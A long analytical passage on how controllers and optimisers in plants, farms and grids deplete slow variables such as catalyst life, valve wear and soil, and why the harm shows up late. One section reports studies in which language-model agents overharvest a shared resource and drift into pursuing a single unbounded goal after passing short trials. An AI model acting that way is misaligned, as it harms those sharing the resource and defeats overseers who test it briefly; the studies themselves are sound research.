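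That figure describes how well the controller has worked so far. The account does not report how far or how often the valves move, or how often they need repair. The controller keeps the liquid within 5 per cent of its target level, and the staff would like 2 per cent. Holding a level more tightly often takes more valve movements, so reaching 2 per cent could shorten the life of the valves.

Interlocks offer little protection against this kind of loss. An interlock on the liquid level stops the column from flooding, but the valves can wear out while the level stays within its limits. Similarly, a temperature interlock set at 400 °C would allow ten years of operation at 399 °C.

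### Advice to operators at Evonik and Dangote

Evonik, a German chemical company, uses models that recommend settings, but its staff make the decision. According to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, the company introduced them at plants in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. Engineers ran more than a million simulations and built fast models from the results, combining machine learning with equations for heat and chemical reactions. The models search for the conditions that use the least energy while keeping the product within its specification.

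One application separates 1-butene from similar molecules by distillation. After operators received a dashboard based on the models in late 2024, daily steam use was 6 per cent lower on average. Chemical Processing, which reported the results in November 2026, describes the saving as "associated with" the dashboard. This caution is appropriate because a before-and-after comparison may also reflect changes in feed or demand. The report does not cover wear or fouling.

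Operators can reject a recommendation if they recognise that it would strain the equipment. This safeguard may weaken because Evonik is developing a way to transfer the results to its control systems automatically. Its second application is a reaction that joins butene molecules into larger ones and normally needs a catalyst. If the million simulations use a constant value for the catalyst's activity, the recommended conditions will become less accurate as the real catalyst ages.

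Another Evonik project directly concerns a slow variable, catalyst life. In April 2026, Evonik and Imubit, an American software company, announced a pilot in Singapore focused on "real-time catalyst life insights". The software advises operators but does not control the plant. The companies said they would also establish performance baselines, which would make later claims easier to judge. However, the trade-offs they plan to quantify are between throughput, yield, stability and energy costs. Unless they also put a price on catalyst life, operators will have to decide for themselves how much of it to give up for an extra tonne of product.

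In October 2026, Honeywell Technologies announced a planned system for the Dangote refinery in Nigeria. The company says the software will help operators find bottlenecks and increase throughput and yield. It estimates a benefit of more than 29 cents a barrel, or over $60 million a year at full capacity. The estimate is based on preliminary data, excludes installation costs, and is not guaranteed. Chemical Processing describes software that helps engineers evaluate possible adjustments, so people would apparently still make the changes. There are no operating results yet, so there is no evidence of how the system affects equipment wear.

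Some of the planned functions should help protect the equipment. The software is meant to detect emerging faults, recommend repairs and reduce unplanned stoppages. In April 2026, Honeywell (2026) had already announced a contract to monitor the refinery's performance and train its operators, partly to make the equipment more reliable.

Extra downtime could cancel a gain of 29 cents a barrel. If the refinery processed 650,000 barrels a day at a margin of $5 each, a lost day would cost $3.25 million. About 18 extra days of stoppage a year would then cancel a $60 million gain, and avoiding 18 days would double it. An evaluation that covered only the first few months could easily miss either effect.

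The software's contribution will also be hard to isolate. Nairametrics' *Honeywell deploys AI at Dangote Refinery, targets $60 million in annual benefits* (2026) reports that the refinery had raised its capacity from 650,000 to 700,000 barrels a day in June and plans to reach 1.4 million by 2028. Throughput and the strain on the equipment will therefore change for other reasons while the software is in use.

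### Controllers that move too much

Learned controllers can cause wear by switching equipment rapidly, which is a well-documented problem. Suppose a tank needs a valve to be half open on average. One controller leaves it at 50 per cent, while another alternates every minute between 45 and 55 per cent. The level in the tank barely changes under the second controller, because each excess cancels the last shortfall, so a reward based on the level gives both controllers nearly the same score. But the second controller moves the valve the equivalent of 144 full strokes a day, or more than 52,000 a year.

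Training can produce such behaviour in two ways. If the reward rises in proportion to the action, the best action is always at one end of the permitted range, and the controller may jump between the ends. A neural network can also respond very differently to almost identical readings, so ordinary sensor noise makes it change its output constantly.

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a remedy called CAPS. It subtracts two penalties from the objective that the training maximises:

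objective − λ_T × |π(s) − π(next s)| − λ_S × |π(s) − π(s + noise)|.

Here π(s) is the action the controller chooses in state s. The first penalty grows when consecutive actions differ, and the second grows when a small change in the reading alters the action. The two λs set the weights of these penalties. On a real quadrotor drone, smoother control cut power consumption by almost 80 per cent. Mysore and colleagues list wear among the harms of jerky control, but the power saving doesn't show how much longer the motors would last.

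The weight on smoothness matters here, as it did for batteries. If overhauling the valve in the tank example costs $5,000 and it lasts 500,000 full strokes, each stroke costs one cent, and the controller's constant adjustments cause $1.44 of wear a day. If those adjustments save $20 of steam a day, the plant should accept the wear. Too much smoothing would lose those savings, and it can also make the controller too slow to respond to a sudden disturbance.

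### Compressor starts and turbine fatigue

Wear in a building's cooling system comes largely from starting the compressor. Each start sends a surge of current through the motor, and the bearings may briefly run short of oil. Suppose a room warms by 2 °C an hour when the compressor is off and cools by 2 °C an hour when it is on. If the controller lets the temperature vary within a 1 °C range, the compressor alternates between half an hour on and half an hour off, so it starts 24 times a day. If the range is only 0.2 °C, it starts 120 times a day. In this simple model, energy use is about the same in both cases, and the narrower range is slightly more comfortable.

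A controller rewarded for comfort and low energy use would therefore score slightly higher by starting the compressor five times as often. If electricity prices change through the day, it may also score higher by switching the compressor off for a few minutes at a time. Engineers can prevent the worst of this with a fixed rule. If the compressor must stay on for at least 15 minutes and then off for at least 15, it can't start more than 48 times a day, whatever the reward.

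The problem is subtler in wind farms because one turbine's settings change the load on another. A turbine leaves a wake of slower, more turbulent air behind it. An upstream turbine can steer its wake away from the next one by turning slightly away from the wind, which may increase the farm's total power. Training a controller only on total power leaves out the effect on the blades and towers.

Metal and composite parts tire under repeated loads, and engineers usually estimate the damage as

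damage ∝ (load range)^m,

where m is around 4 for a steel tower and around 10 for composite blades. A 5 per cent larger load range therefore speeds up fatigue by about 22 per cent in the tower and 63 per cent in the blades.

The high exponent makes averages misleading. If wake steering raises the load range on one turbine's blades by 5 per cent and lowers it on another's by 5 per cent, the average load is unchanged, and so is any penalty in the reward based on it. But one set of blades accumulates fatigue damage 63 per cent faster and the other 40 per cent more slowly, so average damage rises by 11 per cent. Steering can also reduce overall wear, particularly if it moves a turbine fully out of a turbulent wake rather than halfway into one. A penalty based on each turbine's fatigue damage, unlike one based on average load, would distinguish these cases.

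### Estimating wear that no sensor measures

Strokes and starts are easy to count, but the condition of a bearing or an engine is not directly visible. *Health-aware control* estimates that condition from other measurements and uses the estimate to decide how hard to run the machine. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Process Framework for Operating Condition Optimization*, carried out both steps for a bearing and calculated the policy by planning, without reinforcement learning.

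Their model gives the machine a small number of wear states, from new to failed. Each operating speed has its own probabilities of moving to a worse state. A bearing can't recover by itself, so the model rules out movement back to a better one. The software never observes the state. It keeps a *belief*, a probability for each state, and revises it after every reading:

new belief in a state ∝ (chance of this reading in that state) × (chance of having reached that state).

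The calculation is easier to follow for a simpler machine that is either healthy or worn. A healthy machine has a 10 per cent chance of becoming worn each week. Vibration is high in 20 per cent of weeks if the machine is healthy and in 80 per cent if it is worn. If the machine starts out healthy, a high reading after one week raises the probability that it is worn from 10 to 31 per cent. A second high reading a week later raises it to 71 per cent.

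The software can then compare costs. Suppose a worn machine has an even chance of failing in the coming week, a failure costs 25, and a planned replacement costs 6. After the first high reading, the expected cost of failure is 3.8, so waiting is cheaper, at least over one week. After the second, it is 8.8, so replacement is cheaper. Xu and colleagues' method plans further ahead and can also change the machine's speed.

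They estimated their model from laboratory tests in which real bearings ran until their vibration passed a safety limit. They calculated eleven features from each vibration signal, such as its average strength and how sharply it peaked, and fitted six states, the last of which was failure. A conventional model without the ban on recovery moved back to an earlier state about ten times per test on average, as if the bearing's condition had improved.

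The resulting policy runs a bearing slowly while it is probably in good condition and faster once it is partly worn, then replaces it shortly before it is likely to fail. It chose the lowest speed when the estimated probability of the best state was 82 per cent, and replacement when the estimated probability of failure was 50 per cent. Speeding up a worn bearing can make economic sense because, if the owner will soon replace it anyway, its remaining life has a low shadow price, as with a catalyst near the end of a fixed run.

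But the data suggest another explanation. The published probabilities give the average number of cycles the bearing spends in each state, which is 1 divided by the chance of leaving that state in any one cycle.

| Wear state | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 14.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 (worst) | 1.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
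| Total cycles before failure | 26.9 | 24.0 | 18.3 |

In this model, a bearing that has reached state 3 survives about 14 more cycles at high speed but only 4 at low speed. The planner therefore gains nothing by slowing down, though a real bearing might behave differently. In the laboratory, the slowest test also had the heaviest load, 12 kilonewtons compared with 10 in the fastest, so the data can't separate the effect of speed from that of load. The listed lifetimes were 158 minutes at the slowest speed, 339 at the middle speed and 114 at the fastest, which shows no clear relation between speed and wear.

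Xu and colleagues tested the policy in 500 simulations of 50,000 cycles each. A cycle earned 1.2, 1.3 or 1.5 units depending on the speed, a planned replacement cost 6, and a failure cost 25. The policy earned 14,617 units on average. Always running at the lowest speed earned 11,127 and always running at the middle speed earned 5,846, while always running at the highest speed lost 9,213.

The 31 per cent advantage over the best fixed speed is substantial, but part of it may not come from changing speed. The fixed-speed policies apparently replaced bearings only after they failed, so a policy that kept one speed but replaced bearings in time might have done nearly as well. The size of the differences is also uncertain. According to the published probabilities, a bearing that always runs fast should earn about 27 units before a failure that costs 25, which is a small profit, but the simulation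 showed a large loss.

The policy also depended on the number of wear states. It chose replacement in 3.5 per cent of decisions with four states and in 1.3 per cent with eight. The number of states is a technical choice that few managers would notice, but it could considerably change the maintenance bill of a plant that adopted the method.

The second case used records from NASA's simulator of aircraft engines, which produces readings from 21 sensors as an engine wears. The estimated life closely followed the true life, particularly near failure. These engines all ran under one operating condition, so the policy could choose only whether to keep the engine running or carry out maintenance. The wear estimates were tested on real bearings and simulated engines, but the evidence that the policies earn more comes entirely from simulation.

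### Controllers that work around the damage

A controller can know how worn a machine is and still do nothing to preserve it. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, trained simulated robots to keep working with weakened joints. Each joint has a health value between 0 and 1, and

movement carried out = health × movement commanded.

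A joint with a health of 0.6 delivers 60 per cent of what the controller commands. Because the controller doesn't receive the health values, a second neural network estimates them from the last ten commands and the robot's responses, and the controller then shifts effort towards the healthier joints.

The table compares three controllers: one trained on healthy robots, one trained on damaged robots without health estimates, and one trained with the estimates. The first two rows give the average reward and the last gives the success rate.

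| Task | Healthy training | Damaged training | With health estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot on flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Four-legged robot on flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Robot arm stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |

Training with damaged robots helped only a little, or not at all, so most of the improvement came from the health estimates. But the simulator imposes the damage, usually at a fixed level for the whole trial, and nothing the controller does makes the damage worse, so sparing a joint for later brings no benefit.

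This is compensation, as when refinery operators heat an ageing catalyst. It is useful for a robot that must finish a task, but it could hide the damage from anyone who monitors only task performance. On a real machine, the extra effort might also wear out the healthy joints. If the simulator reduced each joint's health according to its effort, the controller could be trained to balance current performance against future performance.

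Other work optimises a machine's maintenance rather than its operation. Yasuno (2026), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Condition-Based Maintenance of Multi-Pump Equipment*, trained software to decide when to service a group of pumps, taking their ageing into account. Its reward combines the risk of abnormal operation, maintenance costs, steady spending and safety. Of three strategies, the one that put safety first returned 3.91 times its cost but needed 31 per cent more investment than the alternatives. If that result holds for real pumps, cautious maintenance can be more profitable. But this software doesn't control how hard the pumps run, so a separate production controller could keep wearing them out while the maintenance software kept scheduling repairs.

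### Agents that can see the stock

Much of the work in all these methods goes into estimating a hidden variable. Other experiments test what happens when the slow variable is directly visible. The optimisers in these experiments are language-model agents, programs in which the kind of model used in chatbots decides what to do by writing text.

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim, in which five agents share a renewable resource. In one version, the resource is fish in a lake that can hold 100 tonnes of them. Each month the agents learn the size of the stock, decide how much to catch, and discuss the results. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tonnes. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, it collapses. The other versions use a shared pasture and river pollution instead of fish.

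From a full lake, the group can take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, or 10 each. If each agent takes 12, the lake holds 80 tonnes the next month and 40 the month after, and the third catch empties it. The agents would collect a total of 160 tonnes, compared with 600 over a year if each took 10 a month.

Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested nevertheless failed to sustain the resource. Even the best kept it going for the full twelve months in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to one another, or when they were prompted to consider what would happen if everyone did the same as them. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the models' inability to work out how their actions would affect the group in the long run.

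That is a failure of prediction, much like that of the machine operator who assumed the wrong law of wear, and better models could overcome it. But even an agent that predicts perfectly would have an incentive to take too much. Suppose the group is taking 50 tonnes a month and one agent takes an extra tonne. Next month there are 98 tonnes instead of 100, and the group must catch 2 tonnes less to restore the stock. If the five agents share that loss equally, the one that took the extra tonne gains 1 tonne and loses 0.4. A single agent with the lake to itself would gain 1 tonne and lose 2. The steam companies at The Geysers had the same incentive to take too much, and would have had it even with perfect pressure measurements.

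Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model agents manage well when they work alone and so bear the whole loss. Their test, *BioBlue*, is a set of simple, long-running tasks. Some involve a renewable resource. Others require the agent to keep a quantity near a target, as an animal does with its body temperature, or to balance several goals. The agents read the relevant quantities as text at every step, so they did not have to estimate them.

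The language-model agents often behaved well at first. In some trials they succeeded to the end, but in others they abandoned the target, pushed one quantity ever higher and rarely recovered. The problem was worst when they had several or competing objectives. Pihlakas and colleagues argue that the models had not simply become incoherent, because their errors consistently resembled those of an optimiser with a single unlimited goal.

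The delay matters to anyone who tests such an agent before giving it control of equipment. An agent that behaves well for the first 30 steps and fails by the 80th will pass a 30-step trial. This can happen without anything wearing out, because the agent's behaviour changes even though the resource could have lasted indefinitely.

Both experiments used models that are now outdated, so their failure rates are weak evidence about agents in use today. A more capable model should find the sustainable catch easily. Whether five of them would keep to it depends on what each one's instructions reward, because an agent still profits from taking an extra tonne under the lake's rules.

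## Why the harm appears late

Agents that overfish the simulated lake can empty it in three months. In the industrial cases, the harm took from about a year to several decades to appear. A slow decline explains why output held up for so long, but not why people made so little use of the time they had.

### Four parts of the delay

The *run-down time* lasts from the start of the damaging practice until output falls or something fails. Meanwhile, people have to record a sign of the decline, work out its cause, and apply a remedy large enough to stop it. The harm arrives before the remedy if

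measuring + diagnosis + action > run-down.

A long run-down time therefore postpones the harm and also gives people longer to prevent it.

*A Resilience Approach to Integrated Assessment* (Walker, 2005) describes a farming region where the run-down took much longer than in any case above. Settlers cleared trees from the upper part of Australia's Goulburn-Broken catchment more than a century ago. With the trees gone, more water reached the water table, which rose and brought up salt from deep in the soil. The water table had been more than 25 metres down in most places, and it ruins farmland once it comes within about 2 metres of the surface. Farming seemed to prosper for decades while the water rose towards that level.

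In the table below, the dominant part is run-down in cases where people could have responded much faster than the margin ran out. In other cases, it is the longest of the other three parts. A dash means there is no date in the evidence.

| Case | Run-down | Measuring | Diagnosis | Action | Dominant part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrotreater catalyst (faster-ageing example) | 2.3 years | Months | – | Days, by slowing the unit | Run-down |
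| Grid battery (British simulation, no wear charge) | 13.8 years | Days from cycle counts, years from capacity | – | Days, by changing the software | Run-down |
| The Geysers | 27 years (1960–1987) | 8 years (to 1968) | 4 years (to 1972) | 25 years (to 1997) | Action |
| Chinese croplands | 10 to 15 years in the Qiyang plots | Up to 30 years (1980–2010) | None, same study | 3 to 13 years | Measuring |
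| Davis-Besse | 4 years of fast corrosion (1998–2002) | Under 2 years | 2 to 4 years (to March 2002) | Plant already shut down | Diagnosis |
| Hatfield | – | Before the accident | Before the accident | Unfinished when the rail broke | Action |
| Goulburn-Broken | Most of a century | – | – | – | Probably run-down |

The learned controllers at Fadhili and Yokkaichi have no row because nobody has published measurements of wear there.

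Some of these dates depend on whose understanding counts. At The Geysers, diagnosis ended in 1972 if the court's ruling that the steam was finite is enough. If it ended only when the operators began joint studies of injection in 1989, diagnosis took 21 years and action took another 8. Either way, the first pipeline opened ten years after output peaked.

Davis-Besse could also count as a failure of measurement. *Root Cause Analysis of the Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* (Wood, McLaughlin and Loehlein, 2002), FirstEnergy's presentation to the regulator, attributes the late discovery of the leak to inadequate inspection. But staff had recorded rust for years without explaining it. Workers saw the missing steel on 5 March 2002, and according to Nuclear Engineering International, the company sent the regulator a summary of the probable cause only 17 days later.

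### What lengthened each part

Every case began with a large margin, so nothing went wrong at first. Operators then kept the hydrotreater's output up by adding heat, and companies kept output up at The Geysers by adding wells. Such compensation played little part in the battery, because a 10 per cent loss of storage capacity leaves the owner with about 10 per cent less to sell. At Hatfield there was nothing to compensate for, because trains run as punctually on a cracked rail as on a sound one.

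The run-down ended abruptly at Hatfield, in the most acid soils and in the Goulburn-Broken catchment because each crossed a threshold. At Davis-Besse, the threshold was the pressure at which the thin cladding would burst, and the plant shut down before reaching it. The Geysers had no such threshold, and its output declined over several years.

A change takes longest to measure where random variation is larger than the yearly change. Two readings should differ by at least 2.8 times the typical error of one reading before anyone can be fairly sure that the difference is real. If a soil sample is typically wrong by 0.2 pH units and the field loses 0.03 a year, a farmer who compares two samples has to wait about 19 years. Averaging 16 samples each time cuts the error to 0.05 and the wait to less than five years. Noise mattered much less at Davis-Besse, where one look at the bare metal would have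 been enough to see the damage.

Diagnosis took longest where the decline had several plausible causes. Leaking valves and flanges could explain most of the boric acid at Davis-Besse, and low prices could explain part of the lost output at The Geysers. Acid rain was an obvious possible cause in China, but it hardly delayed the diagnosis because the study that established the fall in pH also measured the acid from each source.

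Early rewards mainly delay action. Railtrack had to pay for a speed restriction at once, whereas the rail might have lasted until it was replaced. A battery trader books its income years before the owner needs a new battery. But early rewards can't fully explain the harm to the Chinese croplands, because farmers who kept the same fields would bear much of the later loss themselves. They had no measurement that would have shown them this loss.

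### Holling and Meffe's pathology

*Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management* (Holling and Meffe, 1996) offers a general explanation for this kind of failure. When managers hold a natural resource steady to get a reliable yield, they succeed at first, but the resource loses its ability to withstand shocks. The paper's "Golden Rule" is to keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation. It argues that more regulation can't cure the problem and recommends incentives.

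Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, gives the example of spruce budworm, an insect that strips trees in eastern Canada. Insecticide kept its numbers moderate in the 1950s and 1960s, and the paper industry built more mills. But spraying also left partly protected foliage over larger and more uniform areas, which made a worse outbreak possible than any before. Holling distinguishes how quickly a system returns to normal after a small disturbance from how large a disturbance it can absorb. The sprayed forest recovered well from small disturbances while losing its capacity to absorb large ones.

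In an example from African grassland, steady grazing can itself do the damage. Wild herds graze heavily for short periods and then move on. Heavy grazing favours deep-rooted grasses that survive drought, while the breaks between grazing favour grasses that are more productive but don't survive it. Ranchers who keep a moderate number of cattle on the land all the time give the productive grasses a permanent advantage. The pasture yields more until a drought comes, after which woody shrubs may take over.

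Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, criticised Holling and Meffe and two later writers for stating the theory too loosely to test. He split it into separate elements that researchers can check for individually.

Two of those elements fit the industrial cases well. At The Geysers, early success encouraged people to depend more heavily on the resource, and companies kept opening plants after pressure had begun to fall. Cox also describes "lock-in", in which managers treat a symptom with more of the original remedy. Operators who heat an ageing catalyst can make it age faster, and farmers who add nitrogen to a poor crop can make the soil more acidic.

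The central element, loss of variation, fits these industrial cases badly. Coke builds up on a catalyst whether or not the refinery's output is steady, and smooth operation played no part in the boric acid corrosion of the Davis-Besse reactor head. Variation can even cause the damage. Deep swings in charge wear out a battery much faster than shallow ones, so applying the Golden Rule would shorten the battery's life.

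Cox uses "command and control" to mean too much central authority, but The Geysers, where several companies competed for the same steam, had too little.

Holling himself looked for a counterexample and found warm-blooded animals, which control their temperature tightly and flourish. In the data he collected, the range of internal temperatures that animals can survive was about 40 °C for cold-blooded animals on land, 30 °C for those in water and 20 °C for warm-blooded animals. He concluded that tighter regulation inevitably reduces the resilience of whatever is regulated. Comparing groups that differ in many other ways is weak evidence that the loss is inevitable. The comparison does show that a tightly controlled system can last if it keeps getting the resources that control requires, which for a warm-blooded animal means about ten times the energy a cold-blooded one uses.

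### Rasmussen's drift towards the boundary

Jens Rasmussen, who had worked for decades on industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, explains in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) how reasonable decisions can use up a safety margin without anyone choosing to. He pictures work inside three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the organisation, crossing the second overloads the staff, and crossing the third may cause an accident. Managers press for lower costs and staff look for ways to reduce effort. People discover cheaper and easier methods through small variations in daily work, so practice tends to move towards the accident boundary.

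Backup defences hide this movement, because breaking one has no immediate visible effect. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People in ship design, harbour design, cargo, passenger management and scheduling had each tried to save money or time, and none could see how their decisions combined.

Davis-Besse fits this account closely. NRC inspectors describe the reactor vessel as part of one of three principal barriers against the release of radioactive material, so the plant could lose most of one barrier and still run normally. Managers postponed the larger openings, repaired only some of the flanges and stopped the cleaning early, and each decision saved money or time or reduced radiation exposure. Rasmussen also argues that a plant's staff should keep checking that the assumptions in its risk analysis hold. Regular inspection of the head was one such assumption,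 but Davis-Besse had stopped tracking it by the end of 1994.

The theory applies less well to the battery. A trader that ignores wear follows the same rule throughout, so its behaviour doesn't drift, but the battery deteriorates until it can no longer sustain that behaviour. An auditor who looks only for changes in working practice would miss the problem. The Hatfield rail also differs from Rasmussen's hidden defences, because the people responsible knew it was in poor condition.

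Rasmussen says that technology changes faster than management, and management faster than law, which helps explain why action is slow. The fast corrosion at Davis-Besse took four years, while he says that American regulators typically needed 6 to 10 years to write an adequate detailed rule.

He also doubts that a larger margin delays the harm much, since people adapt to it. If engineers double the margin and operators then use it up twice as fast, it lasts no longer than before.

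*Going Solid*, a paper on patient safety, points out that Rasmussen's model is descriptive, so it doesn't specify where an organisation ought to operate. The model also doesn't give a speed of drift, so it can't predict any of the run-down times in the table. Organisations that kept their margins through decades of strong cost pressure would be evidence against the model, unless they were also under an equally strong opposing pressure.

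### Smoothing a lake, a fishery and a pasture

In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) used simulations to test the claim that steadiness causes fragility. They asked whether reducing variation over two to four years shrinks an ecosystem's "safe operating space", the range of conditions in which it is unlikely to cross a known threshold.

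The first model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. The lake stays clear if less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre enter it each year. Between 1.47 and 1.84 grams, phosphorus cycles between the mud and the water, and above 1.84 grams the lake becomes murky and full of algae. An imaginary sewage-plant operator slightly raises or lowers the discharge to offset recent shocks. This reduces the variation in water quality over periods shorter than about six years but increases it over longer periods. The lake then leaves its clear state at a lower phosphorus load than it does without these adjustments.

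In the fishery model, a population can settle at a high or a low level, and heavier fishing brings the high level closer to the point of collapse. Carpenter and colleagues separately tried smoothing the environmental shocks directly and smoothing the catch. Each change made the population collapse at a lower rate of harvest. Smoothing the catch also raised the average harvest slightly, which added to the strain on the population.

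The third model represents a dry pasture where grass competes with woody plants. The manager steadies the amount of grass by burning, cutting or poisoning the woody plants. When the manager smoothed out year-to-year variation, the grass collapsed with fewer cattle than it did without smoothing. When the manager instead reduced the slow variation and accepted more variation from year to year, the grass stayed plentiful at every herd size tested.

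The timing of shocks matters because losses accumulate when bad years come in a row. Suppose a stock loses 1 unit in a bad year and gains 1 in a good year. If bad and good years alternate, the stock never falls more than 1 unit below its starting level. If four bad years come before four good ones, it falls by 4 units, crossing a threshold 3 units down that it would never reach in alternating years.

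Control engineers know a related result as Bode's law. For a linear system under feedback control,

∫ log V(f) df = constant,

where V(f) is the variance at frequency f. Pushing variance down at some frequencies must therefore raise it at others. The lake model covers frequencies up to 0.5 cycles a year, and smoothing reduced variance above about 0.15. If the law applied exactly and smoothing halved the variance throughout that upper range, variance at the slower frequencies would have to rise about fivefold on average. Carpenter and colleagues note that ecosystems are nonlinear and that no equally complete law exists for them.

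### How far the result applies to plants

All three models have random shocks and at least two states in which the ecosystem can remain. A catalyst bed or a steel vessel has neither in the same sense. Coke and corrosion build up, and a few good years don't reverse them. The main finding, that smoothing can cause a collapse without any change in average use, therefore does not apply to parts that simply wear out.

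Bode's law applies here because it comes from control engineering. An engineer who tunes a linear feedback controller to suppress quick disturbances should check whether slower ones have grown. But the law concerns fluctuations in the controlled quantity, so it doesn't show that the equipment will wear out sooner.

Carpenter and colleagues also argue more generally that managers who suppress variation lose information about how a system behaves under different conditions. For example, if the operator who assumed the wrong law of wear always runs the machine at the same speed, no number of records will show whether wear grows with the cube or the fifth power of speed.

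Even for ecosystems, the evidence comes mostly from models. *Should I stay or should I go?*, a simulation of human foragers who divide their effort between habitats, also found a trade-off between lower variance and a larger safe operating space. *Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations* refers to "limited empirical evidence" for sudden shifts in real ecosystems. An experiment that smoothed the harvest in some fisheries or pastures and left others alone would provide much stronger evidence, though it might have to run for decades.

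The safe range can also shrink for reasons unrelated to smoothing. *Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space* modelled an ecosystem that becomes less productive as it loses species. Some harvesting rates were then sustainable only from a good starting state. Similarly, a production rate that suits a fresh catalyst may be too high for a worn one.

### Cases chosen because they went wrong

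Davis-Besse and Hatfield are well documented because they went badly wrong, and Rasmussen drew on court reports of disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. Suppose 100 plants have a hidden decline and staff catch 90 of them early. Accident reports will describe only the other ten, so anyone who relies on those reports will see late discovery in every case, although it happened at one plant in ten.

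This is a serious objection to using the table as a guide to how often harm appears late. It matters less for comparisons that include successes. The battery simulations tested careful and careless traders on the same prices, and the Qiyang experiment included plots whose soil stayed healthy. Davis-Besse can be compared with other plants that had leaking nozzles but reported no similar corrosion.

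To answer the objection properly, researchers would need to choose plants before knowing how they turned out, follow all of them, and record the declines that staff caught early. If plants with heavy compensation or early rewards found their problems no later than the others, those mechanisms would explain much less of the delay than they seem to.

Hindsight also makes warning signs look clearer than they were. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 plants, 10 have hidden corrosion. Rust-coloured dust appears in 9 of those 10 and in 5 per cent of the sound plants. Engineers who investigated every case of dust would open up about 59 plants to find 9 with corrosion. An investigator who visits only a corroded plant afterwards sees the dust and may wonder how anyone missed it. Walker concedes that the early farmers in the Goulburn-Broken catchment are easy to criticise in hindsight.

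Warnings written beforehand are better evidence. Davis-Besse's own procedure linked rust-stained deposits with corrosion, and *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* records that the regulator and the industry recognised the danger to reactor heads in the early 1990s. The drillers at The Geysers argued in court that the steam would run out. These warnings show that people could foresee the harm, but not that they could predict when it would happen.

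A blind test could show how clear the signs were. Researchers would give engineers several years of records from many plants, ending before any damage came to light, and ask which plants to inspect. If the engineers picked out Davis-Besse with few false alarms, it would be hard to excuse the delay by saying the signs were clear only in hindsight. If they also picked dozens of sound plants, the signs were weaker than they look in the investigations.

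### When finding out late is reasonable

Early discovery can cost more than it saves. Suppose an inspection costs c, damage begins with a small probability p in any year, and each year of unnoticed damage costs d. With inspections T years apart, damage goes unnoticed for an average of T/2 years, so the average yearly cost is

c/T + p × d × T/2,

which is lowest when

T = √(2c / (p × d)).

If an inspection costs $10,000, damage has a 2 per cent chance of starting each year, and each unnoticed year costs another $10,000, the best interval between inspections is ten years. An owner may therefore discover damage nine years late without having made a mistake. If each unnoticed year costs $1 million instead, the best interval is one year.

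The formula assumes that the cost grows steadily, which isn't true near a threshold. There, the owner also needs to inspect often enough to leave time for a repair before the margin runs out.

Late discovery may have been reasonable for Chinese soils that still contained plenty of carbonate, because lime can replace what the acid dissolves. It is harder to defend for the acid soils of the south, where yields can collapse. Settling the question would require comparing the cost of an extra national survey with the cost of the lost harvests and the lime needed after 10 to 15 years of avoidable delay.

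At $30 per MWh, the two-year shutdown of Davis-Besse cost roughly $490 million in lost sales. The larger openings would have cost $250,000, so they were worth buying if they reduced the chance of such a shutdown by more than about 1 in 2,000, even ignoring the risk of an accident. A record of the probability the manager had in mind when he put off the decision in 1995 would show whether the delay was a reasonable bet or whether nobody had worked out the odds.

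## Indicators that give earlier warning, and how to act on them

In nearly all the cases above, output changed last. Other measurements changed earlier, but each requires particular records and misses some kinds of damage.

### Measurements that move before output

The effort spent on each unit of output is often the easiest indicator to track, because most plants already record it. Examples are the heat a reactor needs to meet its sulfur limit and the nitrogen a farmer spreads for each tonne of grain. Effort rises when operators compensate for a decline, so it gives no warning of damage they don't need to compensate for, such as a cracked rail. It can also rise because of poorer feed or bad weather, so engineers have to adjust for these before treating a rise as a warning, as refiners do when they normalise bed temperature.

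A cumulative balance of what a process takes and returns, like the one for steam at The Geysers, needs meters on the flows but no access to the stock itself. Suppose an operator extracts 100 units a year and returns 30, and each meter may be wrong by 3 per cent. The true loss is then between 66 and 74 units. If the operator returns 90, the true loss is between 4 and 16, so the balance is least precise when returns nearly match extraction. The balance also doesn't show how much stock remains, so the operator can't tell from it whether losing 10 units a year would exhaust the stock in 5 years or 500.

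Software can also estimate a hidden slow variable from other readings, as it does in health-aware control. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (Fink, Nejjar and colleagues, 2025) reviews this method, known as virtual sensing. It costs less than installing physical sensors and can work in real time. But it depends on a good model and good data, needs recalibrating as conditions drift, and transfers poorly between operating regimes. The last weakness matters here because an optimiser that pushes a machine harder moves it into a regime where engineers have the least data. Xu and colleagues' bearing model, for example, assumes that a given state of wear produces the same range of readings at every speed. Vibration usually changes with speed, so the software could wrongly attribute the effect of a higher speed to wear.

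Operators can also keep one machine, field or well running under the old policy as a comparison unit. Weather, feed and age affect both units, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the new policy. The comparison fails if the units share the slow variable, as wells in one reservoir do, because the new policy then depletes the comparison unit too.

### Detecting a machine that runs too fast

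The machine described earlier loses 2.68 per cent of its life a month when it runs 10 per cent too fast, instead of 1.67 per cent, so its expected wear moves 1.02 percentage points further above normal each month. Suppose wear readings have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the owner investigates when measured wear is two standard deviations, or 10 points, above normal. The expected gap reaches 10 points in about month 10.

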